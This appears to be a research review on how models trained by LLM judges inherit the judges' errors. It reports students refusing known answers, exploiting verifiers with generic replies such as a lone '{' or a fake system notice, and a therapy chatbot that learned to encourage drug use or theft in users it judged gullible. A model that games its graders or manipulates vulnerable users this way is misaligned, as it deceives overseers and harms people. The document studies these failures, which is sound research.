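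This kind of overreach shrinks the swap contrast. Suppose J and K each reject most former capitals but accept different ones. J's student will refuse many of the capitals that only K rejects, and K's student will refuse many that only J rejects. In Yue and Vance's capitals test at the 35% setting, students refused an answer only 11 points (Qwen) or 17 points (Llama) more often when their own judge rejected it and another judge accepted it. These gaps are much smaller than the overall losses because both judges' students were refusing answers throughout the category.

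### Rejections that judges share

Using several judges did not protect right answers about former capitals. When any one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance tried a jury of five judges, which accepted an answer if at least three of them did and was set to accept 35% of answers overall. It rejected eleven of the twelve right answers from the Qwen student and ten from the Llama student. The students then refused to give 85% and 95%, respectively, of the former capitals they had known.

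The jury was nevertheless better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it had been set to accept as many wrong answers as a single judge at the 50% setting, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve. Yue and Vance did not train a student on this more lenient jury. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies groups of judges as a source of reward, similarly warns that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the biases they share.

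The swap contrast therefore leaves out much of these judges' influence. To measure the influence the judges share, Yue and Vance again compared the judges' students with students that were trained on random rejections and declined equally often. At the 35% setting, the gap between refusal rates for former and present-day capitals was 31 to 61 points wider for the judges' students.

### How much comes from the student

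The students would refuse some former capitals even without a judge. Training with random rejections, matched to the overall rate of declining of the judges' students at the 35% setting, made Llama refuse 50% of former capitals and the Qwen student 19%. That is more than half of Llama's loss under the judges and roughly a quarter to a third of the Qwen student's. The students were probably less sure of these answers to begin with.

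Yue and Vance also tried to forecast refusals before training. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the untrained student's internal activations, to predict a judge's verdicts on the training questions. They scored its forecasts by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused question above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe reached 0.93 over 122 runs, while another probe fitted without the judge's verdicts reached 0.90. Using the verdicts raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 in all 35 combinations of judge, student and question set.

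So the student alone is mostly enough to predict which questions it will refuse. Adding the judge's own pattern improves the prediction slightly but consistently. When a trained student refuses a particular answer, the student's prior uncertainty is usually a better first guess at the reason than a peculiarity of its judge.

The difference between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93 doesn't measure how much the judge contributes to the student's errors. A probe with no access to the judge may still pick out obscure subjects, which all the judges tend to reject. AUROC also averages over every question, so it can hide a large change in a small category. Of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions, Llama could correctly answer only 11 about former capitals. A judge could make it refuse all 11 and hardly change the score.

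In another experiment, Yue and Vance graded the student against its own most common answers. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of student and question set, these students scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained on the answer key, even though the method used no judge and no correct labels. They refused to answer about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. When all 32 samples had to agree, the figures rose to 24% and 59%, so a strict enough standard makes students refuse many of these capitals even without a judge.

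The students also learned little from better graders. Those trained with the answer key, the much stronger judge, or a judge that saw the reference answer corrected only about one more answer per 100 new questions than students trained on their own vote.

### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

False acceptances, by contrast, depended on the training judge mainly for questions seen in training. On those questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 points more often than the other judges did, so the student had learned wrong answers that its own judge tended to accept. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points, or 0.09 of the gap on training questions, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.14.

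Yue and Vance calculated the same ratio for other errors, including some that they planted:

| Error in the supervisor's verdicts | Effect on new questions as a fraction of the effect on training questions |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts wrong answers chosen arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on an arbitrary half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
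| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on certain question types | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The likely reason is that a wrong answer usually fits only one question. A student that has learned a wrong birthplace for one author can't use it for another. "I don't know" fits every question, so a student can apply it to a whole category. Long answers also work for any question, which would explain why a grader that accepts them has such a large effect.

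A judge's errors are better divided into those that follow a visible pattern and those tied to a single answer than into false rejections that carry over and false acceptances that don't. Yue and Vance tested directly whether false rejections transfer more because they are easier to predict from the question, and found no clear difference (0.04, interval −0.19 to 0.27). Students also learned from a judge's false acceptances which new questions were worth answering, though not what to answer.

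If a judge wrongly accepts an answer that is general enough, the student can learn to give it to other questions too. In one run, a small student answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge accepted it. This student was trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

False rejections without a clear pattern can also harm a student. On NQ-open, the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because it accepted only certain wordings. The rejections fell on all kinds of questions, and students trained on the key learned to refuse questions in general. Llama declined 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs the Qwen student ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Yue and Vance excluded runs like these from their comparisons of graders, which affected 31 of the 814.

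### How far these results extend

The students were fairly small and answered in only a few words. In 446 further runs with three smaller students, false rejections carried over more weakly. The contrast between the Qwen and Gemma judges on TriviaQA was only 5 or 6 points for the two students with reported figures.

Longer answers remain untested. Yue and Vance considered a task in which students could refuse open-ended requests, and had two judges score untrained students' replies to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The judges' rejections of harmless replies did not concentrate on particular categories. There was therefore no reason to train a student, since the judges had no blind spot to pass on.

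The strict settings also differ from how many judges behave in practice. Gupta and Joshi found in their survey that judges' errors are mostly false acceptances. One weak judge had false-acceptance rates of 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones, and false-rejection rates of 6.8% and 4.4%. For judges like this, the weaker result on false acceptances may be more relevant than the lost capitals.

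Yue and Vance published a list of 95 claims they tested during their analysis, including 10 that failed. When they pooled the two students, all ten of their primary tests, including the contrast between judges and the copied verdicts, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Within each student alone, two of the ten were not significant after correction. They wrote the capitals questions after noticing the judges' rejections in the training data, but before running any model on those questions.

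### Exploits that work on any question

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied false acceptances that are not tied to one question. Some judges of maths answers accept a lone "{" or "Thought process:" as a correct solution, even though they can see the reference answer. A student can give such a reply to any problem, so the error can carry over to new ones.

The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The core experiment had 24 runs, one for each combination of four judges, two problem sets (one hard and one easy), and three random seeds. For a given seed, students trained under different judges started from the same model, so the comparison is close to a supervisor swap.

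The untrained student almost never produced these replies (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues planted 14 patterns by fine-tuning it on examples. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers rotated these shares across the three seeds. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test replies that used it and fooled the judge with a wrong answer rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

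Exploitation depended heavily on the judge. On hard problems, the student exploited R1-Distill-Verifier and Qwen2.5-Math in all three runs each, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in one of three, and xVerify in none. A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model, was more accurate on the student's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the DeepSeek model.

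The student's habits mattered too. In two runs with the same judge but different seeds, the student first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted most often in one run but not in the other. The difference must have come from the seed, which also set how often the student produced each pattern.

To predict the first exploit, Lyu and colleagues combined both factors into a measure called exposure. It is the expected number of rewarded uses of a pattern in each training step, at the start of training:

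exposure = 256 × share of the student's replies with the pattern × judge's false-acceptance rate for it

The 256 is the number of replies per step. In later runs, they planted only two patterns at a time and chose them so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. Three of these six runs are shown here:

| Judge | Planted pattern | Share of student's replies | False-acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
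| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Claim of expert analysis | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Claim of an easy proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Claim of an easy proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

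Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs, and roughly when exploitation would begin. The judge's false-acceptance rate alone would have predicted the wrong pattern in the first two pairs, as would the student's habits alone in the third.

Exposure identified the first exploited pattern equally well in the main experiment, which consisted of the 24 core runs, nine runs with three other judges, and three unseeded control runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of these 36 runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-acceptance rate in only 6, and the highest share of the student's replies in only 2.

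Lyu and colleagues also edited the judges' verdicts, much as Yue and Vance did with the twelve capitals. In four further runs, they made the judge automatically reject one pattern and, before training, recorded a new prediction, based on exposure, of which pattern the student would exploit next. The prediction was correct in three of the four runs. In one of those three, the student switched to the runner-up when the pattern it had been exploiting was blocked, so fixing one flaw in a judge can just lead the student to exploit another.

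Exposure is less informative about what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern also became an exploit and had replaced the first by the end of training. In all three, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. GRPO reinforces a reply only if its reward is above the group's average, so once one exploit fills most of a group, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can replace it.

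GRPO's comparison of each reply with its group also explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of replies to hard problems and about 64% of replies to easy ones. With eight replies per problem, GRPO weights an accepted reply by about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had a much larger effect when the student could rarely earn a reward by solving the problem.

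The design is still not a full swap contrast. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only if the student's own judge accepted it, so part of the link between judge and exploit follows from the definition. Scoring each student's wrong replies with the other judges too would show how much the replies themselves had changed. The planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a student would normally see, but only 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs.

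Planting a bias in the judge instead of the student leads to a similar conclusion about discoverability. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Natural biases are hard to study because researchers observe only the total. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers injected eight known biases into judges, students began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

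Both Yue and Vance's paper and Lyu and colleagues' are preprints from November 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat them.

### The missing supervised swap

All of these swaps used reinforcement learning. As of November 2026, there appears to be no published swap in supervised weak-to-strong fine-tuning with supervisors that are equally accurate and have different blind spots. Several studies come close:

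- Agarwal and colleagues' swap on particle jets mostly used teachers that were stronger than the students.
- Goel and colleagues used weaker supervisors and real language tasks, but did not match the supervisors' accuracy or compare private blind spots.
- *ErrOPD* (2026) trained the same student from teachers with planted errors, but asked which training objectives let an error through. It also concerns learning from a teacher's outputs in general, not from a weaker supervisor.
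- *HuluOPD* did not test its medical students on errors that only another student's teacher made.
- *Accuracy Is Not Value* analyses several weak supervisors of one student mathematically, but all of its experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed set of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34. The paper leaves open whether real supervisors behave this way.

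Results from reinforcement learning may not carry over to supervised training. In reinforcement learning, a judge can only reward or reject answers the student already gives. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the student could also avoid a rejection by saying "I don't know", which made it easy to apply one response to a whole category. A supervised student has to reproduce the label it receives, even one it would never have chosen, and often has no option to decline. If a weak supervisor labels as right a set of wrong chemistry answers that share a visible feature, its student could learn to accept similar answers on new questions. False acceptances might then carry over much more than the ratio of 0.09 suggests.

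## What happens when a trained student meets a supervisor it has not seen?

Researchers can bring in a new supervisor after training instead of retraining a student for every supervisor, which takes a lot of compute. One way is rescoring, where held-out judges score answers the student has already given, to find out which judges miss its errors. The other is to tell the student who will judge its next answers and check whether its errors change to suit that judge.

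### Scoring the same answers again

One of Wang's students had to add up the pictures that three children drew. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Its judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the answer. If a judge from another developer rejects it, the mistake fits the Qwen judge in particular. Otherwise, it fits a weakness that the judges share.

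A held-out judge's acceptance rate means little without a baseline, since some judges accept almost anything. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used a Llama judge to assess programs written by a small model. The judge accepted none of the wrong programs when given a strict prompt and 92% of them when given a more balanced one. Researchers therefore need to compare the judge's acceptance rates on the student's answers from before and after training, using the same judge and prompt for both.

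Wang's measure, the fooled fraction, makes this comparison:

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F₀ is the share of the student's wrong answers that a judge accepts before the student's training, and F is the share it accepts afterwards. If a judge accepts 40% before and 70% after, h is 30/60 = 0.5, because the share rose by 30 points out of a possible 60. An h of 0 means that the judge accepts the same share as before, and a negative h means that it accepts a smaller share.

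### Errors that get past other developers' judges

Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both student and judge. In each round, the student gave four answers to each of 128 school maths problems, and the judge assessed them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The required answer format left the student little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 new problems, the judge accepted 72% of the student's answers before training and 94% afterwards, but only about 20% of all its answers were correct both times.

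Zhou then had other models score the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of three training runs, with fooled fractions calculated from these rates:

| Judge | Before training | After training | Fooled fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
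| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.20 |

The errors became more acceptable to every judge, including those from Google (Gemma) and Meta (Llama). The increase was largest for the training judge, so some of what the student learned seems to fit that judge more than the others. Llama's increase is small partly because Zhou reports the run with the least transfer. Averaged over all three runs, all three families accepted the same 65% of the wrong answers after training. Llama alone must have accepted at least that many, which would put its average fooled fraction at about a third or higher.

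Zhou's figures imply that Llama accepted about 75% of the student's correct answers before training and 65% afterwards, while accepting more wrong ones. A general preference for the student's new style can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised acceptance of correct answers too.

Much of the blind spot that the three judge families share existed before training. All three accepted the same 44% of the untrained student's wrong answers, compared with about 24% (0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76) if they had erred independently. After training, all three newly accepted 255 wrong answers, 117 of which replaced answers that none of them had accepted before. Zhou concludes that training builds a blind spot shared across families, but training seems to have moved more of the student's errors into one the judges already shared.

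Two controls suggest that the judge's reward caused the change. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The second, unplanned control came from repeating the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as student and judge, where Gemma's acceptance rate rose clearly in only three of five runs. Qwen3-4B, which had no part in this training, rescored three of the runs. In two runs where Gemma's acceptance rate had risen, Qwen3-4B's false-acceptance rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64%. In the third, where Gemma's acceptance rate had not risen, Qwen3-4B's false-acceptance rate fell from 35% to 31%. All the runs used the same training procedure, so the procedure alone doesn't make errors acceptable to a new judge.

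Adding judges to the training reward didn't stop a held-out judge from accepting more wrong answers. Zhou trained a student on reward from Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama together, then had Qwen3-14B score its answers. The held-out judge's false-acceptance rate rose from 56% to 85%. Qwen3-14B is related to both the student and one of the training judges, so this doesn't test a judge from an unfamiliar family. Still, the result fits the idea that a student trained on several judges will produce errors that all of them accept, and that another judge will probably accept many of those errors too.

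### Exploits that fit one weak judge

Wang found much less transfer in one case, when Llama-3.2-3B scored wrong answers from the two students that the Qwen judges had accepted. Llama-3.2-3B had played no part in training those students.

| Training judge | Training judge's fooled fraction late in training (0.5B student, 1.5B student) | Llama's fooled fraction on the accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
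| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.05, −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.07 to 0.36, including the 7B judge |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37, 0.41 | 0.07 to 0.36, including the 3B judge |

By the end of training, the weakest judge accepted nearly every wrong answer, but Llama accepted these answers hardly more often than the untrained students' errors. In other runs, Llama initially accepted 45% of the smaller student's wrong answers and 54% of the larger one's. If those starting rates apply here, its acceptance rate rose to 48% for the smaller student and fell to 46% for the larger one. This suggests the students had mostly learned to exploit the weakest judge rather than judges in general.

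Wang classified 40 accepted wrong answers for each Qwen judge. The most common fault was a fluent solution that set the problem up wrongly, which appeared in 25 of the 40 answers under the weakest judge, 26 under the middle one and 15 under the strongest. Cruder mistakes don't explain the difference between the judges, since arithmetic slips appeared in 10 answers under the weakest judge, 12 under the middle one and 9 under the strongest.

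A change in which problems the students got wrong could explain part of the low transfer to Llama. Under the weakest judge, the smaller student's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%, and the larger student's from 61% to 43%. Under the strongest judge, neither student's accuracy had changed by the same point in training. Many of the wrong answers under the weakest judge are therefore to problems the student could once solve, and Llama may find errors on such easy problems more readily. For the training judges, Wang repeated the calculation on 324 problems that both students had always got wrong, and the fooled fractions stayed about the same. Doing this for Llama's verdicts would show whether the low transfer is real.

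Selection may also inflate the values for the stronger judges. Wang rescored only answers that the training judge had accepted, and two judges may accept the same answers even before the student is trained. Suppose Llama accepts 45% of an untrained student's wrong answers, but 60% of the ones that the Qwen judge also accepts. Measured against the 45%, Llama's fooled fraction on those answers would be (60 − 45)/(100 − 45) = 0.27, even though the student had learned nothing. Selection matters little for the weakest judge, which ended up accepting 98% to 99% of wrong answers, but it matters more for the 7B judge, which accepted about half. Some of the apparent transfer from the stronger judges could therefore be agreement that existed before training. Rescoring the untrained student's accepted errors as well would test this.

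Wang points out a further flaw in the values for the 7B judge. Some of the answers marked as wrong were correct, because the program that checked them read the wrong number. In a sample of 50 accepted answers from the larger student, the program made this mistake on 12, so Llama had been right to accept those 12.

Zhou's and Wang's results may therefore be compatible. Zhou's training judge was newer and larger than Wang's weakest one, and other judges may be more likely to miss an error that a capable judge has missed. But Wang's transfer test used only one held-out judge, Llama, which was also the least affected judge in the run that Zhou reports in detail. Another judge might have accepted more of the same answers.

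### The same model as a new judge

A held-out judge can also be the training judge with a different procedure. Zhou showed Qwen3-4B the student's answers and told it to solve each problem itself before scoring them, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it could still see the student's answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2% of them.

Zhou explains this with a bound. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, which gives a limit of 7%. A false-acceptance rate of 72% means the student's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

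The result changes how to interpret a successful transfer. The errors that got past Qwen, Gemma and Llama depended on those models' tendency to rate how plausible an answer looks, not on gaps in their mathematical knowledge, at least for Qwen3-4B. Judges from three developers can share that tendency, so for rescoring, a judge that works differently may be more informative than one from a different company.

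The comparison probably favours the independent solver, though. In the Gemma experiment, the solver also had more room to reason, with up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) against the ordinary judge's 256. The student's errors were also unusually easy to avoid, because they came largely from a format that suppressed reasoning. On problems that are hard even with room to reason, a judge may repeat the student's mistake. Zhou saw a similar limit in programming. Making a model with 8 billion parameters write its own solution before picking the best of 16 programs reduced the gap between its approval and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which could rarely solve the problems, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

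### Telling the student who will judge

Rescoring a student's existing answers can't show whether it would answer differently for another supervisor. To answer differently, the student needs information about which supervisor will score its answers before it gives them. Researchers could train one student under both supervisors C and L, naming in each prompt the supervisor that will score the answer. They would then give the trained student the same test questions twice, changing only the name.

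Here is an invented result, using the questions that only one of the supervisors gets wrong:

| | C's private blind spot | L's private blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student told that C will judge | 30% wrong | 14% wrong |
| Student told that L will judge | 18% wrong | 26% wrong |

The swap contrast is (30 − 14) − (18 − 26) = 24 points. All four error rates come from a single student, so the contrast can't be caused by differences between training runs, which can be large in a normal swap. Question difficulty also cancels out, because each question appears under both names.

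Telling a trained student which supervisor will judge it comes closer to testing supervisor modelling than retraining does. A student retrained under C may only have learned fixed habits, such as treating precise-looking chemistry answers as right, which it would follow whoever was judging. The announcement changes only the supervisor's name and leaves the student's weights the same. If the student's errors change with the name, it must have kept C's pattern separate from L's and used the name to choose between them.

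A student can answer differently for different supervisors without understanding them. The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues used different rules for answering depending on whether the prompt named Alice or Bob, although neither Alice nor Bob judged anything. A student could similarly learn to give precise-looking answers when it sees C's name, without estimating what C would accept.

A student that ignores the announcement is also hard to interpret. It may aim at the truth regardless of the judge, or it may never have learned how C and L differ. Asking it to predict each supervisor's verdict on the test questions would help distinguish these cases. If it predicts the verdicts well but gives both supervisors the same answers, it knows how they differ but doesn't use that information when answering.

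### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a therapy chatbot, using simulated users in place of named judges. Each user described a problem such as gambling, drug use or theft, and another language model rated the chatbot's reply from that user's point of view. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

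Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. The chatbot saw a profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behave well with nearly everyone else.

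Williams and colleagues also tested a trained chatbot, without retraining it, on two versions of the same user profile, one with the traits of a gameable user and one without. Even a minimal version of those traits reliably switched the chatbot from appropriate to harmful advice. When asked in general whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the same chatbot said it never was.

The 2% result depends on how clearly the profile identifies the user. Suppose that encouraging a gameable user gains as much reward as encouraging anyone else loses. Encouragement then raises expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the profile has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest, but if half are, it only has to be more common among them. Experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users therefore make weak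 cues look more useful than they would be to a student that rarely meets a gameable user.

In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and Williams and colleagues varied the cue:

- **Favourite colour.** The profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles hinted at gullibility.
- **No profile, subtle differences in the message.** The chatbot had difficulty telling the users apart after one message but not after two.
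- **No profile, identical opening messages.** The chatbot could learn about the user only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

The colour experiment is the most useful for finding out what a student's errors follow. A word like "gullible" may affect how any chatbot talks to someone, and might even make it more careful. A liking for red gives no such reason to treat someone differently, so the chatbot must have learned from the feedback that these users reward encouragement. But colour is such a simple cue that the chatbot could have just linked red with encouragement, without representing what a user wants or why.

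The experiment with identical openings is harder to explain with a fixed cue, because the chatbot had to pick up the difference between users during the conversation. It made many mistakes. If there had been equal numbers of each kind of user, about one in five of its harmful conversations (20 out of 95) would have been with people who penalized it for them.

Ordinary tests can miss errors of this kind. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, which contained no such profiles. A developer who tests a student without naming a judge, or with only one judge, could miss errors that the student makes for a different judge.

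These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues did not expect the same targeting with most paid annotators. A model in training usually has no information about which annotator will score its answer, so it can learn only what works on average. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, because the conversation can reveal who they are. Wang's students had no information about the judge, since their prompt contained only the maths problem and instructions for the answer format.

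### When the name also tells the student something else

The users in the therapy experiment both received the advice and judged it. A chatbot may have good reasons to answer different people differently, so a change in its answers doesn't always mean that it is seeking approval. That experiment is fairly clear because encouraging theft is bad advice for anyone. In a less clear case, a student told that a chemist will judge its answer might leave out basic explanations because a chemist doesn't need them. The announcement test therefore works best with questions that have one right answer, whoever is asking.

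A supervisor's name can also carry information about the question. If C scores mostly chemistry answers in training, "C will judge this" is a hint that the question is about chemistry. The student might answer differently because of that hint rather than because of C's errors.

This problem already appeared in an early experiment with names as inputs. Geva and colleagues, whose work on held-out writers was a forerunner of leaving one supervisor out, also added an identifier for the person who wrote each question to the text the model saw. Accuracy rose on all three of their datasets:

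| Dataset | Without the writer's identifier | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other gains are statistically significant and show that the model could use a person's identity. The model wasn't necessarily adapting to anyone's judgment, though. These people wrote the questions as well as deciding on the answers, so the identifier could have helped by indicating a writer's favourite topics, phrasing or ways of inventing wrong options.

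Leaving a supervisor's name out of the prompt may not hide its identity either. Geva and colleagues trained a model to recognize a dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those of MNLI. A model that relies on writers' habits can be less accurate when the writers change. When they held out five groups of five less productive writers from OpenBookQA, accuracy on each group's questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. A student could likewise recognize supervisor C from the wording of the questions that C usually scores.

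Randomly assigning a supervisor to score each training question would solve most of this, because the supervisor's name would then contain no information about the question's topic or wording. Researchers should also swap the names between training runs, so that a student's prior associations with a name, or with a colour like red, can't produce the contrast. A third name, for a supervisor that is always right, would show how much the answers change merely because the prompt names a supervisor.

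Whoever marks the student's answers should not see the supervisor's name, because a marker influenced by it could report a difference between two supervisors even if the student gave both the same answer. Williams and colleagues found that the user's profile had a similar effect on the language model they used to measure harm. For milder problems such as overspending, the model counted encouragement as harmful only if the profile showed that the user was gullible. They estimated that this limited the measured rate of harm to about 85% when the profile left gullibility out.

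### Supervisors known only from a description

A memorized link between a supervisor's name and a set of errors doesn't help a student with a supervisor it has not seen, so researchers could describe the new supervisor instead. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) tests a related ability in systems that learn from many unreliable annotators. Such a system separately estimates the correct label and how well each annotator performs. The experiment simulated 100 annotators, using 75 to label the training data and holding out the other 25. Given a description of each annotator, including their accuracy on different classes and groups of examples, the system could estimate how well the held-out annotators would perform. It could not have done this from arbitrary identifiers, because it would not have learned what the new ones meant.

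That system's designers told it to model the annotators, and the descriptions largely stated what it had to predict. One could test whether a language model would use descriptions this way without being asked by training a student under several judges, each with a short description, and then telling it that a new judge never checks units. If the student starts making more mistakes with units before the new judge has scored any answers, the change can't be a habit learned from that judge's verdicts. The student would have had to work out what the judge would accept, which is much closer to supervisor modelling than anything a change of training judge can show.

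Reading that someone ignores units might simply make a model careless about units. To rule this out, researchers could give the student the same description of a person who will read the answer but has no influence on the score. If the extra mistakes appear only when the described person is the judge, the student is responding to that person's role in the scoring.

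## When does a student take over a supervisor's errors, and when does it drop them?

A supervisor swap can give a contrast of zero even if both students saw their supervisors' errors throughout training. A student may be unable to represent the pattern behind the errors, and therefore unable to fit them. Or it may never make such errors itself, in which case it can't learn them from a training method that only adjusts what it already does. Neither case would show that the student tends to learn correct answers over errors, so researchers can't interpret a null result until they know whether the student could have learned the errors.

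### Patterned and random errors

Burns and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They fed science questions to a model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations as a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. The supervisors and students were linear probes, which compute an answer by adding up weighted features. Students used all the features, while each supervisor used only the first few, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the other features a weight of zero. The supervisors were trained on 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

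Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of labels:

- With the supervisors' own labels, students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the errors.
- With correct labels flipped at random until they were no more accurate than the supervisors' labels, students became much more accurate than the labels.
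- With labels from a supervisor that used 300 features, some of them then flipped at random, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

In the mixed case, the student seems to have dropped the random errors and kept the patterned ones. A student's improvement over its labels is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped copying its supervisor's errors. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is right 80% of the time and researchers flip 10% of its labels at random. The labels are then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% correct. A student that ignores the flips but copies every patterned error still scores 80%. If a student trained on true labels scores 90%, the performance gap recovered is (80 − 74)/(90 − 74) = 0.375, even though the first student has learned the supervisor's whole blind spot. Swapping supervisors could detect this if researchers sort the test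 questions by the supervisors' original, unflipped verdicts.

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places. In each set, they flipped the labels of a different group of examples: the longest, the shortest, a random selection, or those on which a student trained on the true labels was least confident or most confidently right. Students' results varied widely across these sets. Students trained on labels from a real small model often improved at first and then learned the model's errors. They learned errors on the longest examples much sooner, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

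The same swap could therefore give a small contrast early in training and a large one later, so researchers should measure the contrast at several points.

Two of these sets of labels would make a good swap, the one that mislabels the longest examples and the one that mislabels the shortest. They are equally accurate, and they share no errors if each mislabels less than half of the examples. Burns and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap each student recovered and how often it agreed with its own supervisor. To turn this into a swap, researchers would also have to score each student on the examples that the other student's supervisor mislabels.

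### The part of an error that a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a mathematical account of which errors pass to the student. It assumes numerical answers, squared error, and a linear student. In the simplest case, the student can only give answers in some space S, such as all weighted sums of its features. Training then projects the labels onto S, which means it finds the answers in S closest to the labels.

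Let f be the correct answers and e the supervisor's error, so that the labels are f + e. Let P stand for the projection and Q for whatever the projection leaves out. The student learns Pf + Pe. Subtracting the correct answers leaves an error of Pe − Qf. These two parts are at right angles, so their squared sizes add up:

student's risk = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

If a developer mixes labels from several supervisors, the formula becomes:

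R(w) = A + wᵀΓw

- R(w) is the student's risk, meaning its average squared error against the correct answers.
- A is ‖Qf‖², the risk of a truth-trained student.
- w lists the weight given to each supervisor's labels, and the weights add up to 1.
- Γ is a matrix that describes the inherited errors. Its entry for supervisors j and k is the inner product of Peⱼ and Peₖ. The diagonal entries give the squared size of each supervisor's inherited error, and the others show how far two inherited errors point the same way.

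The product wᵀΓw is the squared size of the inherited error after mixing. The rest of a supervisor's error, Qe, makes the supervisor less accurate, but the student never inherits it.

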